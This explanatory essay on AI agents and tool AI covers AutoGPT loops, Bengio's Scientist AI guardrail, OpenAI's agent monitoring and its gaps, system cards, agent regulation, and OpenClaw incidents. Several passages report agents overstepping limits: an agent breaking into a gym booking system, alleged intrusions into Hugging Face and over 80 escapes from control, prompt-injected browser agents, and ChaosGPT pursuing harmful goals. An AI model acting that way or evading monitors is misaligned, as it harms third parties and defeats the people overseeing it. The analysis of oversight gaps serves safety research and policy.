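Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not present any of this as a refutation of tool AI. They said it might be safer to build no agents and instead develop oracles, AIs that only answer questions, though they worried that oracles might unexpectedly develop goals as they became more capable. Their advice was for people who were going to invest in agents anyway.

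### Was AutoGPT an agent at all?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post proposed testing whether a system is an agent by whether it reliably steers the world in a particular direction, even when its starting conditions vary. The invented kettle run shows how the result depends on what counts as part of the system. ShopGPT's goal was to save a report recommending an electric kettle for under £40. Suppose the first review site it tries is offline.

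GPT-4 alone fails the test. Given a prompt, it returns a command to open the review. It cannot open a web page itself, so no report appears whether the site works or not. The goal also comes from outside, in the prompt, and given a different prompt, GPT-4 writes about something else.

GPT-4 with Richards's code can pass. When a review page fails to open, the code includes the error in the next prompt, GPT-4 picks another review from the search results, and the run still ends with a saved report. The code also puts the goal into every prompt, which makes the goal part of the system. In practice, AutoGPT passed only some of the time because it often got stuck after an error.

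If the system includes the user, it passes the test easily, because the user can type a correction, restart the program or write the report by hand. But a person with ChatGPT or a shopping catalogue would also pass. Every system defined this way includes a capable person, so the test can't separate tools from agents. It also doesn't show whether the person or the model is making the decisions. Fall was present throughout HustleGPT, but he had promised to follow nearly all of GPT-4's instructions.

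The test distinguishes ChatGPT from AutoGPT only if "the system" means the model plus the code around it. Altman could truthfully say that GPT-4 waited for an input, even while Richards's users were running an agent, though a poor one.

AutoGPT was also sensitive to starting conditions that would hardly affect a person. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language model agents as normal agents, argues that adding memory and tools does not fix this, because the underlying model still keeps no state of its own, gives replies that vary by chance, and is sensitive to wording. A person would treat requests for "a cheap kettle" and "an inexpensive kettle" as the same errand, but an agent like AutoGPT might run different searches and recommend different kettles. The paper recommends measuring properties such as an agent's consistency and persistence before, during and after deployment, instead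 of assuming them.

### Why the answer depends on the frame

The kettle example varied only the boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of the question "is this an agent?" requires a similar choice. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed for agency:

1. *The system has a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
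2. *It is the source of its own actions.* When AutoGPT ran a search, GPT-4 had chosen the command, a Python function had carried it out, and a user might have pressed "y". Which of these is the source depends on which causes the observer includes in the description.
3. *It has a goal.* Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. An observer therefore needs a rule for which goals are meaningful, such as whether talking about goals is a useful way to understand the system.
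4. *It adapts its behaviour to what it receives.* GPT-4's weights stayed fixed during a run, so one observer may call it a function that never changes. Another may count any change of output in response to new input, and then AutoGPT adapted on every cycle.

Abel and colleagues call a set of choices on all four points a reference frame. They argue that a system has or lacks agency only relative to such a frame, just as a passenger on a train is moving relative to the track but not to the seat. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose between frames.

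Even talking about "the model alone" requires choosing which code to count as part of the model. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token. Separate code picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so every ChatGPT answer comes from a small loop. Most people count this loop as part of the model without noticing, but don't count AutoGPT's loop.

The same is true of Karnofsky's example, Google Maps. Gwern points out that many drivers follow its routes, and this changes the traffic. Although Maps only displays a route on a screen, it and its users can together fill a quiet street with cars.

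The dispute about AutoGPT matters even if whether a program counts as an agent depends on the observer's frame. Observers can disagree about whether a program "decided" to send an email, but not about whether the email arrived. For safety, the useful boundary includes everything between a person's goal and its effects on other people. A developer may be right that a model is not an agent, but that claim doesn't cover the program a customer builds with it.

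### Bengio's Scientist AI

In May 2023, Bengio cited AutoGPT as proof that people could turn language models with "little or no agency" into goal-driven systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* relayed the general argument, using GPT-4 playing Minecraft as one example. Yet Bengio also proposed a new form of tool AI that month.

Bengio's post *AI Scientists* (7 May 2023, since revised) described an AI modelled on an ideal scientist. It would build theories about the world and answer questions, while people would take all the actions. Bengio argued that its developers could avoid the alignment problem altogether because they would not have to give it any goals.

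The method is Bayesian inference, which keeps every theory that fits the data and weights each one by its probability. The probability of an answer is then an average over the theories:

```
P(answer | question, data) =
    sum over all theories of
    P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)
```

Simple theories that explain the data well get the most weight. Nobody could list all the possible theories, so Bengio suggested training large neural networks to approximate the result.

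This design does not stop a customer from putting the AI in a loop, and Bengio did not claim it would. He wrote that guidelines for safe AI would not prevent malicious or unwitting people from building unsafe systems, especially if those systems brought an advantage in war or business. He considered this mainly a political and legal problem. He suggested banning powerful autonomous AIs unless somebody had proved them safe, and pointed to the agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples to learn from. Both look easier to enforce than a ban on loops, because human cloning earns little money and a reactor can't be copied from GitHub the way software can.

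One reader of Bengio's proposal for a Scientist AI wrote that turning it into an agent might take no more than putting it inside a program like AutoGPT. *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* compared the proposal to tool AI and raised Karnofsky's old worry that people with bad aims can use a tool to do great harm.

In the revised post, Bengio divides the system into two networks. The AI Scientist only produces theories, in a form comparable to scientific papers. The second network learns from the first to answer questions, and Bengio calls it the AI Agent because people can use its answers to act. If each question contains a goal and the latest sensor readings, the answers can direct one action after another. Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 would need only these answers. Bengio therefore calls only the AI Scientist "safest", since it can't directly answer a question such as "how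 do I achieve this goal?"

The revision also proposes using the AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of major harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a very small limit that people set. Averaging over theories matters because an unlikely one may predict disaster. Suppose two theories fit the data. One, with a probability of 99%, predicts that the action is harmless, and the other predicts a disaster. An AI that used only the more likely theory would report no danger. Averaging over both gives a 1% chance of disaster, so a guardrail with a limit of one in a million would block the action.

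People setting the limit would have to account for how many actions an agent takes. If an agent took a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing major harm, the chance that at least one would cause major harm would be about 63%.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents a fuller version of the design. This Scientist AI has no lasting goals or awareness of its own situation, and it can only calculate probabilities for answers. The paper argues that removing either its goals or its means of acting would be enough to prevent agency, but the design restricts both as a precaution. The paper also acknowledges that the system could become an agent, either unintentionally or because somebody deliberately modifies it. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recommended using such AIs to monitor agents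 and called for regulation as well.

Using a tool to check what agents do is more realistic than asking everyone to stick to tools, because it allows for Gwern's prediction that people will want agents. But the checking has to be fast and accurate enough to keep up with the agents. Otherwise, by Amdahl's law, it will limit the speed of the whole system, and companies will have a reason to remove it.

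Critics still raise the older objection to tool AI. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps, one of which is to build an agent that will do it. A person would still have to carry out that step, but AutoGPT's popularity suggests that many people would be willing to.

There is also a good reply on Bengio's side, from a commenter discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. If developers select a system for how well it brings about certain outcomes, they almost certainly get an agent. If they don't, a little scaffolding may still turn it into one, but they can choose not to add it. For example, AutoGPT's users could stop the loop and still have a useful chat model, whereas people can't so easily remove goal-seeking that a model acquired in training.

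*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to establish this kind of safety mathematically. The argument relies on "consequence-invariance", which roughly requires that a prediction's effects play no part in how the AI arrives at it. Without this property, an AI might predict a bank run because the prediction would cause one and so come true. The paper combines this requirement with a guardrail and a bound on the risk of harm. When it appeared in June 2026, the case was still theoretical, with requirements for a future design, while companies were already selling agents.

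Consequence-invariance would make the predictor itself safer, but a customer's program can still have a goal and choose questions that serve it. A developer that runs both the predictor and the guardrail on its own computers could withhold dangerous answers from that program, but recognising them is hard when the program splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions. If customers can download the predictor, they can remove the guardrail, much as AutoGPT's users could turn off the approval step.

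## Who answers for safety when someone else adds the loop?

By spring 2023, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 and outside developers had written the loops, but nobody had published a safety test of GPT-4 running inside AutoGPT or BabyAGI. Richards released AutoGPT under an open-source licence with no warranty and included a disclaimer assigning all risk to the user.

In a footnote to its GPT-4 safety report, OpenAI explained that it often analysed a "system" consisting of GPT-4, use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, all of which it ran itself. A customer's loop was outside this system, and OpenAI acknowledged that the report did not cover the full range of abilities people could use GPT-4 to unlock.

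### The developer, the builder and the user

The model's developer is the obvious candidate for closing the gap, because it knows the model best and has the most money. It could test each new model in the kinds of loop that customers are likely to build, but it has to guess what those are. Ten optional tools, each switched on or off, make 1,024 different agents even with the same prompt.

Richards, who built AutoGPT, knew which commands it offered, what its prompt contained and when it asked for approval. He could have run it on a hundred tasks in continuous mode and published the results. But he couldn't retrain GPT-4 or test it before its release. A builder may also be one person working over a weekend. And anybody can change the code after it is tested; ChaosGPT, for example, was a modified copy of AutoGPT.

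Only the user knows what the agent is meant to do, which accounts it can reach and whether anyone is watching it. It seems fair to hold users responsible if they ask for something harmful. It is harder to blame a user who asks for a report on kettles if a hostile web page then takes over the agent. That user can't inspect the model and probably hasn't read the agent's code.

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ways for all these parties to make agents safer, but left open how much responsibility each party had.

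### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell the reader to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The page behind the link makes the email an attack, but the model never receives that page. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would inconvenience honest users.

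They make the same point about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that host models can also monitor accounts. A reviewer who can see hundreds of queries from one account, and perhaps evidence of a completed attack, can judge intent much better than a model can from a single prompt.

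This fits AutoGPT's helper agents well, because they received a task without the user's goal. It fits ChaosGPT less well, because its main model received the goals in every prompt and still went along with them. Mythos 5 also attacked in AISI's replays, although when asked, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Better training might have changed both models' behavior without any change to the loop.

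Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which were the more likely dangers for an ordinary AutoGPT user. They also made exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe accepted many of their points but not the general rule. He argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that finding the right place takes skill.

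A more practical reply is that only the developer can test a closed model before release, retrain it or withdraw it, whatever safety is a property of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much retraining can help. In OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection from third-party content, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from roughly one in 27 to about one in 480 with Astra. Builders who switched to Astra could get a more resistant agent without rewriting their code.

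The security company Gray Swan allowed 15 attack attempts in each of its scenarios and estimated that at least one would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who builds an agent that reads email from strangers still has to plan for the attacks that succeed.

Withdrawal is an even clearer case. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It restored access on 1 July. Until then, every product that depended on either model had to do without it, whoever had written the loop. Neither an agent builder nor a developer that has let people download its model can cut off access for every product that uses it.

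Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "least cost avoider" principle from law and economics, which gives the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply. By that principle, resistance to prompt injection is largely the developer's job, because one training run helps every customer. The builder is responsible for permissions and default settings, and the user for the choice of goals and accounts. The principle doesn't settle who should pay if all three took reasonable care and the agent still did damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally owe society part of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but they saw no legal tool to make developers pay.

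### What a 2026 system card covers

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI companies to avoid building the most powerful attack set-up they could. A company that built one might find that its model was good at hacking, have no way to prevent the hacking, and then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. In 2026 OpenAI did much of what they had thought unlikely.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. It asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and in the core of an operating system, and to turn them into working attacks. Experts supervised the runs but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took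 another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took at most 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework, and released it with stronger safeguards.

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center used a simple loop and earlier versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's 2026 test is much closer to what a determined stranger could build.

If Astra can break into a browser from inside Codex, it can probably do so from any equally good scaffold, unless OpenAI's safeguards stop it. Reassuring test results don't carry over as easily to other people's loops. OpenAI called its capability tests a "lower bound" and wrote that other scaffolding could bring out more capability.

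The same is true of the tests of Astra's behaviour. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks and found about half as many serious warning signs with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that the result was better evidence of risk inside OpenAI than of safety among customers, whose work is different.

One experiment shows directly how much can depend on text outside the model. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. In some runs, it added a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI's own users get this policy by default. These are the rates of bad outcomes:

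| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any bad outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

A builder who put GPT-5.6 Sol in a new loop and left out the policy could have created an agent about five times as likely to spend money without permission. With Astra, the policy makes much less difference because OpenAI has trained more of the caution into the model. This supports O'Keefe's view that developers can sometimes move safety into the model. However, the tests were deliberately difficult, and the rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use.

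OpenAI also monitors customers' agents for signs that they are exceeding their instructions, for instance by deleting things the user wanted to keep. An automated system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause the conversation. It covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, which lets other companies' programs use Astra, but not the Chat Completions API, because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time.

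That exception may matter for loops like AutoGPT, which read commands from the model's ordinary text and so never needed a tool feature. A programmer could probably still build an agent this way on the interface OpenAI leaves out, although OpenAI's separate checks for dangerous biology and hacking would apply. Even on the Responses API, some programs send each request separately, with nothing to identify the conversation it belongs to. The monitor can check those requests one by one, but it can't assemble them into a history or pause the run. AutoGPT's calls to GPT-4 were separate in the same way.

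When OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, it added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. An outsider who builds a similar agent on Astra would have to write an equivalent appendix without OpenAI's help.

### What agent companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that train their own models. The index found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

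Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the builders could often point to a long safety report from their supplier. The researchers deliberately left those reports out of the count. Some companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries out a user's task without asking for further approval, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before a purchase. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025 security researchers showed that attackers could give Comet commands through a malicious web page. Perplexity depends on other companies' models for much of its service, but it decided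 how often Comet should ask for approval.

HubSpot's Breeze agents involve yet another party. HubSpot provides templates, its software selects an OpenAI model, and a business customer fills in the instructions. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a customer record changes can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers can't examine the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls. HubSpot publishes data security certificates, but these don't show how an agent will behave when it has access to customer records.

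The researchers also found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including Breeze. AutoGPT's users could at least press Ctrl+C.

### Model or system in law

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give system builders enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

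The duties for systems depend mostly on what the system is used for. The strictest apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and start later than the duties for models. They fall mainly on the company that puts the system on the market, while organisations that use it have lighter duties.

A hobbyist's loop can fall outside all of these rules. Its author has not developed a model. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or have certain uses that require transparency. It puts no duties on people who use a system for purely personal purposes. A company that used AutoGPT to sort job applications could become responsible for the whole system.

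In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most powerful models with tools and scaffolds like those they expect people to use. This would have been good practice for GPT-4, but it depends on what the developer expects, and few people expected AutoGPT in early March 2023.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. When harm would come from a model combined with other software, the risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would contribute materially. If it would, the developer's duties still apply even when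 someone else added the loop. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places duties on large developers of frontier models.

None of these laws would have required Richards or Nakajima to test an agent before publishing it. Ordinary law, including negligence and computer crime law, still applies to builders and users, but courts normally consider it only after something has gone wrong.

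In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a case where the division of responsibility is simpler. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of unsafe testing. The allegations include an intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and more than 80 escapes from control. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the agents, so it can't attribute their behavior to a loop that another developer added.

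### OpenClaw

In early 2026 the agent OpenClaw repeated much of AutoGPT's history, with more at stake. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a free, open-source assistant for jobs such as managing calendars and summarising email. Its earlier names included Clawdbot and Moltbot. A Hacker News post drew attention to it in late January, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Agents Unleashed*. By 5 February it had over 145,000 stars on GitHub, according to *OpenClaw security 101* (Sergey, 2026). AutoGPT's total after three years was only about a quarter higher.

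Like AutoGPT, OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and relies on models that other companies developed, but it can reach much more of the user's life. According to Sergey, it can access the user's files, email, calendar and web browser, the computer's command line, and messaging services including WhatsApp and Slack. In April 2023, AutoGPT had no standard commands for private messages.

Things went wrong within days. More than 1,800 copies of OpenClaw that people had left exposed to the internet leaked passwords, API keys and other data, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026). Users could also install "skills", add-ons that other users had written. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* counted about 6,000 in a catalogue with no moderation of uploads, and some turned out to be malicious.

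The party that could most easily have prevented the harm is different for each of these problems. Steinberger could change an unsafe default once, while 1,800 users would each have had to notice it. But he couldn't make people install updates. Whoever ran the catalogue could have screened the skills. No model developer could have tested all the combinations, since 6,000 skills make about 18 million pairs.

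A later incident suggests that some responsibility lies with the model's developer. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that also removed someone from the gym's waiting list. If the owner hadn't asked for a break-in, the model chose that method, and its developer was best placed to train it not to, though the owner had still given the agent its task and access.

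Several parties acted this time. Meta and other large technology companies banned OpenClaw at work, according to a second AI-generated OECD summary, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026). Later versions of OpenClaw had safer default settings. TechBullion reports that Google banned users, reportedly thousands, for overloading its Antigravity service through OpenClaw. Google seems to have been protecting its computing capacity rather than the public, but if the report is right, a model supplier can cut off a loop when it wants to.

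OpenAI's response changed the most from 2023, when it seems to have made no public statement about AutoGPT. In February 2026 it hired Steinberger. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026) explains that OpenClaw was expected to stay open source under a foundation, with OpenAI's support. OpenAI would then be helping to maintain a loop that it doesn't own and that also runs on its competitors' models. It could use that role to test its models in OpenClaw before releasing them, though supporting the project doesn't oblige it to.

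The agents of 2023 mostly got stuck before they could do much damage. By 2026 the models could complete their tasks, and people had connected them to accounts worth stealing. Companies were still struggling with this in November, when *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) called OpenClaw very useful but a source of major security challenges. An employee who installs it at work can give it access to everything they can open, even though the company never chose the model, the loop or the skills.
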